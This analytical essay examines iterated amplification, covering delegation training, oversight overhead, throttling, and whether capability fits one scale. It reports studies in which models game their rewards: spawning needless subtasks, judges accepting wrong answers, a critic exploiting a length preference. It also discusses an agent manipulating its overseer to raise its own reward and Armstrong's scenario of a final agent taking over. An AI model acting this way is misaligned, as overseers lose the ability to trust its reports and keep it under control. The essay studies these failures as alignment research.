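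A delegating system can evidently learn bad ways to divide work as well as good ones. When a small change to the reward made the bonus depend on the number of subtasks that succeeded rather than the share, the agents launched many copies to do easy, unnecessary work. Their success on the actual task fell sharply after about 40 training steps.

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (October 2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues tried to make such training less dependent on outside judges. Before an agent hands a subtask to a copy of itself, it writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for success. The same model later uses the rubric to score the copy's work. To teach the model to write good rubrics, the researchers had several copies attempt the same subtask, checked which attempts succeeded, and rewarded rubrics that scored the successful attempts above the failures.

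They tested the 4-billion-parameter model on TextCraft-Synth and on TextWorld-Sync, a set of text games that require coordination. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

| | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 23.1 | 13.0 |
| Untrained, delegating | 26.4 | 16.8 |
| Trained alone by RL (better of two algorithms) | 33.1 | 39.3 |
| Trained to delegate, by the method of Gandhi and colleagues | 68.9 | 51.9 |
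| Trained to delegate, scored by untrained rubrics | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| The same with trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| The same with trained rubrics and a reward for useful splits | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Delegating added less than four points before the model was trained and much more afterwards. Measuring f before training would therefore make amplification look almost useless, so a small early gain from amplification need not mean that the series will stall. H could presumably learn to divide work better too, though H would need some way to find out which divisions worked.

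The comparison puts agents working alone at a disadvantage. Lyu and colleagues limited every agent to 20 steps in the game, but an agent that launches copies gets another 20 for each copy. In the experiments of Gandhi and colleagues, the agent working alone took an average of 60 steps on the medium tasks that both kinds of agent solved, and 252 on the hard ones. With only 20 steps, the agent working alone solved none of the hard tasks, probably because the limit made them impossible.

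Trained rubrics reduced the need for outside judgement but didn't remove it. On TextWorld-Sync, the full method called an outside language model about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 for the earlier method. The game's outcome still determined whether the whole task had succeeded. When the researchers also rewarded rubrics for spreading out their scores, regardless of whether better work scored higher, success on TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

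These loops have no fixed amplifier, because training changes both how the system divides its work and how it does each piece. Their end point therefore depends on what RL can teach the whole delegating system. Neither team showed that its agents had reached that limit, and Lyu and colleagues reported results after a fixed number of updates.

We also can't determine r exactly from the agents that worked alone, since their training covered only medium tasks in one experiment and their step limit was very low in the other. But on tasks of the kind used in training, Gandhi and colleagues' delegating agent did better than the same model trained alone on a correct reward. Distillation can bring an agent up to r only if the amplified system performs at least that well. Neither team trained a single agent to reproduce what the delegating system could do, so nobody knows how much of the advantage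 would survive distillation.

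## What reaching the ceiling costs

The performance claim covers only the level that the series of agents eventually reaches, but the computation needed to reach it matters too. Suppose iterated amplification takes a hundred times as much computation as ordinary RL. A rival with the same total computation could then use ordinary RL to train a larger agent or to train for longer. Because r depends on the available computation, the rival would have a higher ceiling.

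The difference depends on how much extra computation raises the ceiling. If every tenfold increase in computation raises it by 5 points, a hundredfold overhead leaves the safer developer 10 points behind a rival with the same budget. An overhead of 20% leaves a gap of 0.4 points.

These are all training costs. The cost of running the finished agent stays the same because the agent works without the overseer. Christiano made this point in *ai control on cheap*, where expensive oversight is used only to produce training data.

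Training a model can take much more compute than using it. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest concepts that guide a large model's attempts at a problem. To score eight sets of suggestions during training, the large model makes 1,024 attempts and a judge checks every one. After training, running the small model adds less than 0.3% to the compute needed for the large model's usual 128 attempts.

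Hubinger calls a method performance-competitive if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. It is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. He expected the imitation form of amplification to be training-competitive for work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

### Four sources of extra cost

In 2017, Christiano listed four things that determine the cost of training:

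- **Slowdown.** Learning a reward and training robustly may take more attempts by the agent than training on a reward that someone simply supplies. (Robust training may also cost some capability, which is a separate loss.)
- **Consultation rate.** The amplified overseer judges some fraction of the agent's attempts.
- **Price of a judgement.** One judgement by the amplified overseer costs as much as some number of attempts by the agent.
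- **Number of agents.** A series of N agents could take N times as long to train as one.

For a single agent, the overhead is the slowdown plus the consultation rate times the price of a judgement. Christiano wrote that he would be happy with

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

Here the slowdown adds 10%. The overseer's judgements add another 10%, because it judges one attempt in 10,000 and each judgement takes as many resources as 1,000 attempts.

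The table shows what the overseer's judgements alone add to the cost of training.

| Attempts judged | Price: 100 attempts | Price: 1,000 attempts | Price: 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 1,000% | 1,000,000% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 10,000% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |

A judgement need not cost more in later rounds. If H always makes 1,000 consultations and every agent is equally fast, H with a₁₀ costs no more than H with a₀. But H's own time may cost more than the consultations. Suppose a judgement takes an hour of H's time at $50, and each attempt or consultation costs one cent. The judgement then costs $60, of which $10 is for consultations. If H judges one attempt in 10,000, oversight adds 60% to the $100 cost of those attempts. Developers could reduce this by replacing H with a model for some judgements, which Hubinger suggests doing more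 often when the model is confident.

The number of agents matters less if the early ones are quick to train. If each agent needs a fifth as much training as its successor, the whole series needs at most 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + … = 1.25 times as much training as the last agent, however many agents there are. If every agent also has the 20% overhead, the total is at most 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times that of ordinary training. But if each agent needs nine tenths as much training as its successor, a long series needs up to ten times as much as its last agent. This is a real risk when amplification adds little in each round, because neighbouring agents then have similar abilities and probably need similar amounts of training. Starting each agent from its predecessor's weights would avoid some of the repeated training.

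Christiano's main goal was sublinear overhead, meaning that the overhead approaches zero as a fraction of the total as the underlying algorithms become stronger. For example, if ordinary training takes T units of computation and the scheme adds √T, the overhead is 10% of T at T = 100 and 1% at T = 10,000. An overhead that stays at 20% is not sublinear. In *ai control on cheap*, he aimed for a modest additive overhead that doesn't depend on the task's difficulty or the AI's capability. Such an overhead is sublinear if stronger algorithms use more computation.

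He didn't think safety required this. He suspected society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more, or perhaps even twice as much. But he thought researchers should aim for no overhead, because many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies would turn out to be completely impractical.

### Consulting the overseer less often

*ai control on cheap* describes a way to train on the overseer's judgement while rarely asking for it. Suppose there is also a cheap reward R, such as the money an agent earns. The agent receives R on every attempt. On a fraction ε of attempts, the overseer also gives a score S, and the agent receives an extra reward of

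(S − R) / ε

If ε = 1%, R = 0.6 and S = 0.5, the agent receives 0.6 on 99 attempts out of 100 and 0.6 − 10 = −9.4 on the other one. The average is 0.5, which is what it would receive if the overseer scored every attempt.

Rare, large corrections add noise to the rewards, which slows learning. The noise is smaller when R is closer to S, so Christiano proposed replacing R with a learned model of the overseer's scores and setting ε to roughly the model's typical error. By that rule, his consultation rate of 0.01% requires a typical error of 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the error is 0.01 instead, consulting at the same rate makes the noise in a single reward about as large as the whole scale. The agent then needs more attempts to learn, which offsets some of the saving on judgements.

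A learned model can take little compute to run. *PAIR* (2026) estimates the time needed to score every step of an agent's work over 500 training steps, about 770,000 scores in all. A language model acting as judge would need about 107 hours on a graphics processor, while a small model that reads the agent's internal activations would need about two and a half minutes, after some initial training.

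Christiano expected the difficulty of learning the overseer's scores to depend on what people approve of, not on how hard the agent's task is. If so, the overhead could stay fixed as tasks get harder. His expectation seems doubtful for the transit system, because a model would have to know a lot about transit to predict the scores of good designs. He also recognised that guarding against adversarial errors requires consulting the overseer at some minimum rate.

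### Training and consulting one agent

The most direct way to avoid training many agents is to train only one. H consults the current agent while scoring its work, so the overseer improves whenever the agent does. We can also think of this as training a new agent after every update, starting from its predecessor's weights so that it doesn't have to relearn anything. Developers also don't have to decide when to end a round. Christiano thought this version was more practical, and would have been surprised if a long series of separate agents worked well.

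The convergence proof no longer applies directly, because it assumes that aₙ stays fixed while aₙ₊₁ learns everything that the overseer can do and the algorithm can learn. With a single agent, the overseer changes after every update, before the agent has caught up. An update may also make the agent a worse assistant, which makes the next reward worse. The proof would still be a reasonable guide if the overseer changed slowly enough for the agent to keep catching up, but somebody would have to show that it does.

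A single agent could also get stuck manipulating H in ways that raise its own reward. Suppose that, as H's assistant, it says confident answers are usually right. H then scores confident answers higher, and training makes the agent answer more confidently. If H also scores the advice, H may ask the agent whether the advice was good, and the agent may say yes. Honest answers and honest advice would then earn less, so further training wouldn't correct the manipulation. In a series of separate agents, a₀ has finished training by the time it advises H about a₁, so a₁'s rewards can't reinforce a₀'s bad advice.

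Something similar happened in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), where one model, Gemma-3-12B, answered school mathematics problems and also judged the answers. In three of five runs, the judge accepted a growing share of wrong answers. A different judge, tested on wrong answers from two of those runs, accepted 62% and 64% of them after only reading them, but at most 1% when it first had to commit to its own solution. Training with this precaution prevented the problem in all three runs that used it. However, the precaution would require H to do the whole task before scoring an answer, so H would lose any benefit from checking often being easier than finding a solution.

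Christiano suggests having H sometimes judge without the agent's help or consult an older copy of the agent. Both remedies bring back some of the structure of a series, perhaps using fewer resources. In the experiments of *RLSR* (2025), agents quickly learned to fool small judges, while the stronger GPT-4o resisted. An older copy therefore shouldn't lag too far behind the agent it helps to judge.

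One can also keep the judge fixed and train only the critic that helps it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and also criticised them for a weaker, fixed judge. Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on correct answers gave 77.3%.

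This shows that a single model that is still learning can give useful advice to the judge of its own work. But the critic's reward went up when the solver's went down, and H's assistants in Christiano's scheme have no such built-in opposition. Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of the critic's criticisms, because it had been winning nearly every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long ones.

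### Throttling

ALBA's oversight lemma requires the overseer to be more capable than the agent, but RL training could break this requirement. If the ceiling is 70 and the overseer, H with a₀, is at 38, training could take a₁ past 38. ALBA therefore relies on throttling, which means deliberately limiting the learning algorithm so that capability rises slowly. A developer might use a smaller network or stop training early, then relax the limit in the next round, when the overseer is stronger.

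With separate agents, throttling need not reduce final performance. A limit of exactly 38 for a₁ satisfies the third condition, because the condition requires only the overseer's level. But nobody can set the limit that precisely. If it is always a few points too low, the agents lose a few points every round, and these losses can build up.

With a single agent, there are no rounds in which to adjust the limit, so developers would have to compare the agent throughout training with an overseer whose ability keeps changing. Lowering the learning rate would only delay when the agent overtakes the overseer. Christiano considered this a more serious problem than manipulation for any version of the scheme that depends on throttling, and he offered no solution.

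### Overhead in recent experiments

The 2018 experiments needed about twice the computation per question, on small tasks with a hand-written overseer. More recent measurements of language models that learn with help from other models show what resources elaborate oversight takes in practice, though these models weren't trained with iterated amplification.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model both to answer medical questions and to write the criteria for scoring the answers, with a small set of extra weights for each role. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge pairs of answers, rewarding them for making the right choice and for writing critiques that agreed with human ones. It also trained another model to predict the critique reward where no human critique existed.

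| Experiment | Simpler training | With added oversight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 33.9 hours | 60.5 hours | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 156 seconds per step | 196 seconds per step | 26% |
| Wang and colleagues, 32 billion parameters | 655 seconds per step | 766 seconds per step | 17% |

These increases are in time, and the increases in computation may be larger. Ding and colleagues scored four answers against four sets of criteria, which quadrupled the number of judgements per question, but an outside service ran the judge and handled many requests at once. Wang and colleagues' increases would have been 85% and 33% if they had started scoring only after the models finished writing. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports a similar saving for agents that operate computers. Judging the agents' work while they were still acting cut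 the overhead, which was mostly time spent waiting for the judge, from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round.

The fall from 26% to 17% is consistent with sublinear overhead, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The overhead fell partly because an outside model compared the critiques, which took about 113 seconds per step for both sizes. In iterated amplification the assistants are copies of the agent, so each judgement also takes more compute when the agent is larger. The overhead would then fall only if H needed fewer judgements or fewer consultations.

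Kenton and colleagues found that debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and because they cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They did not report the total resources debate required.

### How far behind would a safe system be?

Readers argued about the likely penalty in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which compares the two methods. One commenter, Ofer, thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the scheme. Developers might have to use only models they could verify or understand, while their rivals could use anything that worked.

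Ofer imagined that OpenAI, with $10 million a year, could build an artificial general intelligence in X years if it ignored safety. The table gives Ofer's credence that building an aligned version with iterated amplification would take at most a given multiple of X.

| At most | 1.1X | 1.5X | 2X | 5X | 10X | 100X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 3% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 60% |

This leaves a 40% chance that it would take more than a hundred times as long. But Ofer defined iterated amplification narrowly, with distillation consisting only of supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. That excludes the version that uses RL, which is the one the performance claim is about. Ofer was also estimating years of work, not computation. A safe method could take decades to invent and then add only 20% to the computation each training run needs, so these figures don't contradict Christiano's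 arithmetic.

Wei Dai was pessimistic for the more general reason that someone who optimises only for efficiency will probably get more of it than someone who also has to make the system safe. This is much like the earlier point that a developer who ignores safety has more systems to choose from, and it doesn't show how large the penalty is. Dai acknowledged that people like Christiano had more detailed reasons for optimism, and wondered whether to defer to them.

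One of those reasons, given in *ai control on cheap*, is that the overseer can spend hours on a decision that took the agent a minute, with help from assistants as capable as the agent. The overseer could then take account of everything the agent knows about what people value, and training on the overseer's scores would lose nothing. Christiano also argued that an aligned system only a tenth as efficient as its rivals would be useful, because it could oversee the training of an efficient one. The inefficiency would then affect training rather than use, but this works only if training preserves what the slow system can do. Dai quoted Christiano as finding every approach to making distillation safe very difficult but seeing no convincing "deal-breakers".

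In the comments, Christiano put the chance that "we'd be fine without any kind of coordination" at about 50%. Dai asked which risks the figure covered and what "fine" meant. Ofer thought amplification might be the most promising approach available but expected it to need help from governments, which might have to stop anyone with $10 million from buying millions of hours of computing time.

Christiano had argued elsewhere that early research would also help people coordinate, by giving them a stronger reason to do so if the technical problem turned out to be very hard. Dai doubted that the evidence would be clear enough. If a safety method makes little progress, the goal may be impossible, but the method may also be wrong, the researchers may not be good enough, or they may have started too early. Dai expected optimists to remain optimistic until it was too late to prepare.

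## What the idea of a capability level leaves out

Any estimate of how far a safe system would fall behind its rivals assumes that we can say how capable each system is. Christiano's proof makes the same assumption, and he ended it by remarking that all of it relies on a "leaky abstraction" of capabilities. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets us ignore details, and it leaks when those details still affect the result. For example, a program may use the same command to open a file on a distant computer as on its own disk, so the programmer can ignore the network until the connection fails.

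A capability level leaves out, among other things, which tasks an agent is good at and how much it helps an overseer. The proof may fail wherever its conclusion depends on information the level leaves out.

### Which tasks count

Suppose one agent scores 80 in programming and 40 in medicine, and another scores 60 and 65. If both subjects count equally, the second agent is ahead, with 62.5 against 60. If programming counts for three quarters of the total, the first agent is ahead, with 70 against 61.25.

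A series that goes from the first agent to the second rises on one scale and falls on the other. Monotonicity may also hold on only one of the scales, so whether step 4 of the proof is valid can depend on the choice of tasks.

Real rankings depend on the tasks too. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and also calculates versions for single fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, which does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models do worse on mathematics than their other results would suggest. The gap was within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7,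 but for earlier models it was large enough that their rank against a close rival could depend on which field we compare.

A badly chosen scale could miss the progress of the series altogether. Pretraining loss measures how well a language model predicts text before any RL, so it doesn't measure what RL adds, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's article, GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower index score. If every agent in the series started from the same pretrained model, a scale based on this loss would put them all at the same level.

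### A ceiling that moves

Steps 1 and 5 of the proof treat the RL ceiling, r, as one fixed level. But r depends on details that few people would consider part of the algorithm.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to study how language models improve during RL, mostly on mathematics problems with known answers. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

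pass rate = start + (limit − start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, M is the computation at which half of the improvement has occurred, and B determines how steep the curve is. The curve's limit is a fair estimate of the performance RL would reach with unlimited computation. This limit changed with the loss function and the batch size, and it was higher for a larger model. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated answers and the software that trained the model had been computing slightly different probabilities for the same words.

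With a limited budget, the recipe with the higher limit isn't always better. Suppose two recipes start at 30% with B = 1. The first has a limit of 52% and M = 1,000 hours, and the second has a limit of 61% and M = 3,000 hours. After 1,000 hours the first leads 41% to 38%, but after 10,000 hours the second leads 54% to 50%.

This doesn't undermine the performance claim if we compare iterated amplification with ordinary RL that uses the same recipe and budget. A ceiling that changes from round to round is a bigger problem. RL can reinforce only answers that the agent tries, so what an agent can learn depends on the model it starts from, and therefore on what earlier overseers rewarded. Suppose one round of training reduces the probability that the agent tries a useful strategy from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 attempts, the original agent would try it about 100 times, but the new agent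 would probably never try it.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that such changes can be improvements or declines. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model by RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. They also counted how many problems a model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts. This number often fell even when the model's first attempts improved, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

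Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies in Qwen's answers before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but about 13% of the new answers used a strategy absent from all 16 of the original model's answers to the same question. RL had made some rare strategies common and some common ones rare. These experiments cover only one round of training on correct answers, so they don't show whether the losses would build up over several rounds.

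If they did, the series could stop short of the algorithm's original ceiling. In the earlier run, with f(a) = 20 + 0.9a and a ceiling of 70, lowering the ceiling by 5 points after every round would give agents at 20, 38, 54.2 and 60, followed by one at 55. The developer could keep the agent at 60, but that is 10 points below what the algorithm could have learned at the start. Training every agent afresh from the same original model would keep the ceiling fixed, but it would take more training because earlier training would not be reused.

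### When equal agents help unequally

Both f(a) and monotonicity assume that H does equally well with any two assistants at the same level. Step 4 fails if this isn't true.

Suppose half of a test is factual questions and half is calculations. H alone scores 40 on the facts and 80 on the calculations, for an average of 60. With an assistant, H does as well on each half as the better of H and the assistant could alone.

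| Assistant | Facts | Calculations | Assistant's average | H's average with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Second | 30 | 80 | 55 | 60 |

Both assistants are at capability level 55, but the second adds nothing to what H can already do. The function f therefore can't exist, because f(55) would have to equal both 80 and 60.

Suppose the algorithm can learn up to 80 on each half, and training preserves everything the overseer can do. A series that starts with the first assistant reaches 80 on both halves in one round. A series that starts with the second produces an agent with scores of 40 and 80, the same as H's own, and never improves again. This happens even though the crossing condition holds at every level below 80. The condition holds because H averages 60 even with a useless assistant, and the first assistant raises that average to 80. The stuck agent has a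 higher average than the first assistant but is less useful to H.

Scoring the two halves separately restores monotonicity in this example, but then we need the stronger conditions for skills that can't be ranked. Even separate scores might leave out something that matters to H. For instance, two assistants that give identical answers may differ in how clearly they explain them or in whether they warn H when they are guessing.

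### Power in more than one dimension

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Current thoughts on Paul Christiano’s research agenda* that thinking of power as one-dimensional is highly misleading. People who know a lot can be influential without many resources. Gaining resources can make their knowledge worse, because others then have more reason to deceive them. If agents face similar trade-offs, a series of them could improve in one respect while getting worse in another.

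Christiano replied in the comments that he didn't think he relied on a one-dimensional model. He did use concepts like total influence, but by that he meant the outcome of competition and bargaining, which depends on both knowledge and resources. When he said that one system could "win in a fistfight", he meant all possible fights, including science, persuasion, economic competition and war.

This reply combines two different orderings. If one system ranks at least as high as another only when it does at least as well in every kind of contest, many pairs can't be ranked, as in Christiano's lattice. Total influence does give every system a number, but that number depends on which other systems are competing and what they are competing over. Contest results may also form a cycle. If X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z and Z usually beats X, no assignment of levels fits all three results. Step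 4 would then fail, because it assumes that an overseer at least as good as one above a given level is also above that level.

Taylor also argued that the scheme is hard to analyze formally. An analysis would need an adequate model of human thinking and a way to compare the agent's abilities with those of a red team, which searches for inputs that make the agent misbehave. A formal account of power in general would require progress in decision theory and logical uncertainty, the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or refuted. Taylor thought Christiano had shown at most that each part of the scheme might plausibly work, and that such arguments are hard to act on because they lack a detailed model that could lead to a proof.

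Christiano was more optimistic. He thought that concepts such as optimisation power would be enough to analyse amplification and red teams, without a model of human thinking. He aimed for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence for them, and didn't expect it to be fully formal.

Christiano wrote that an aligned AI needs only to be competent and to help people stay in control while they work out what they want. One commenter replied that an AI that can't work out what someone would value after long reflection is incompetent in at least one respect, and probably in others. If the definition of capability leaves out this ability, an AI could match the underlying algorithm's capability and still lack it.

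### How well one scale describes AI systems

Whether a single scale is a good approximation is something we can partly test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper curve. A model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

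One number per model predicts the models' scores well, which it wouldn't do if they had very different strengths. Epoch AI also found that different benchmarks rank models in similar orders. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Factor analysis and principal component analysis are related methods for finding a few hidden quantities that account for most of the variation in scores. The table compares four studies: Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites.

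| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards | About half |

The result depends partly on the choice of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions another study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and argues that we can trust such results only if the tests cover nearly all the relevant abilities.

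Besides the first factor, Epoch AI found a weaker one that goes with being good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognised this pattern as a description of Claude. The second factor was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. A statistical model with one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark fitted the scores best. Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard score left the overall order much the same, but only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there. After adjustment for general ability and model size, models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the instruction-following benchmark and lower on MuSR, which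 tests reasoning about stories. Many of the models are variants of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

A single capability scale may also fit newer models less well. In Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, the first factor explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Reasoning models learned by RL to reason at length, so the change might matter for iterated amplification. But both groups are small, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

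A large first factor is weaker support for f(a) than it looks, because much of it may come from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a model's mathematics score is its general level plus some amount d, and its coding score is its general level minus d. If the standard deviation is 10 for general level and 3 for d, one factor explains 92% of the variance. Among models released at about the same time, the standard deviation of general level might be only 2 while that of d is still 3, and general level then explains just 31%. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to agree more for this reason. Monotonicity has to hold even when the better assistant is only slightly better, so the differences among models at about the same level matter most.

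Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the single factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the deep world, any improvement from amplification would spread to other tasks, including the questions H asks in the next round, whereas in the contingent world a series could improve only at what H rewards. Epoch AI took the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent world. None of these analyses measured how much a model helps an overseer.

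### Can an agent be aligned at a given capacity?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questioned whether one can separate an agent's capability from its aims. In *ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?*, he wrote that ALBA was good in practice but had a conceptual problem. It is supposed to increase an aligned agent's capacity while keeping it aligned, and he didn't think "aligned" had a meaning independent of capacity.

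His example is a reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones that people think to test. At best, every agent in the series learns this reward. Eventually one is powerful enough to take over, and its overseer doesn't object because they share an objective. The agent then pushes the world into extraordinary circumstances, where the reward no longer matches what people want. The failure appears only with the last agent, but no agent's goals changed, so in a sense the first one already had the fault and was too weak for it to show.

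This affects r, because its definition assumes a correct reward, and a reward that is correct for a weak agent may be wrong for a strong one. It also affects step 4, because an assistant that reliably helped H at one capability level might stop doing so at a higher one.

Christiano agreed that doubting his abstractions was reasonable, and that this was a likely place for his whole approach to break down. But he thought the objection failed if "aligned" meant that an agent is trying its best to do what we want. An overseer that picks a reward for its successor when people can see that maximising it would harm them isn't doing that. It might still pick such a reward out of incompetence, or because it had learned the wrong thing from training, but Christiano wanted to treat those as separate problems. He added that he meant agents that try to do what we want on every input, not just everyday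 ones.

Another commenter expected that people wouldn't notice the harm until later. Christiano answered that he didn't know what the commenter really wanted, even in ordinary circumstances, but could still try to help. He compared this to a supervised learner, which is basically trying to do what he wants during training, though it may fail catastrophically in situations it hasn't seen. Armstrong said this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano replied that the same failure could happen with a correct reward, so it was a general problem of making machine learning reliable, separate from reward design. Armstrong disagreed, because if nothing was wrong with the reward, ALBA seemed unnecessarily complicated.

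Christiano's definition answers the conceptual objection, since someone can try to help at any level of skill. But it doesn't show that training keeps agents trying to help as they get stronger, and the proof depends on that.

### Leaks that could reverse the conclusion

Some of the hidden details affect only how we describe the final agent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but those two numbers are arbitrary. The proof uses only the order of the levels, so stretching the scale can't change whether the series reaches r, although it does change the number of points by which the series falls short. Similarly, a small change in the weights of the tasks might make the final agent look slightly better or worse without affecting the training.

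A detail that affects how well the next overseer does is more dangerous, because it can stop the series. For example, two agents at the same level may help H by different amounts. We can allow for this by assuming the worst. Let h(a) be the lowest level H could end up at, across all the assistants at level a or higher that training could produce. Raising a only removes assistants from this comparison, so h never falls as a rises. If h satisfies the crossing condition at every level up to and including r, the proof works with h in place of f. In the example with facts and calculations, h fails the condition at 60, because H gets no higher than 60 with the stuck agent.

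As with losses in training, how much variation the series can tolerate depends on how far f(r) exceeds r. Suppose H may score up to w points below f(a), depending on the assistant's strengths. With f(a) = 20 + 0.9a and r = 70, the series still reaches the ceiling for any w below 13. With f(a) = 20 + 0.75a, w has to be below 2.5.

More varied tests could help developers estimate w for assistants that are just better at some things than others. They would help much less with the agent in Armstrong's example, which does well on every ordinary test. If training could produce even one such agent near the ceiling, and it would mislead H badly, then h is low at every level below that agent's, and the proof no longer guarantees that the series gets past any of those levels.
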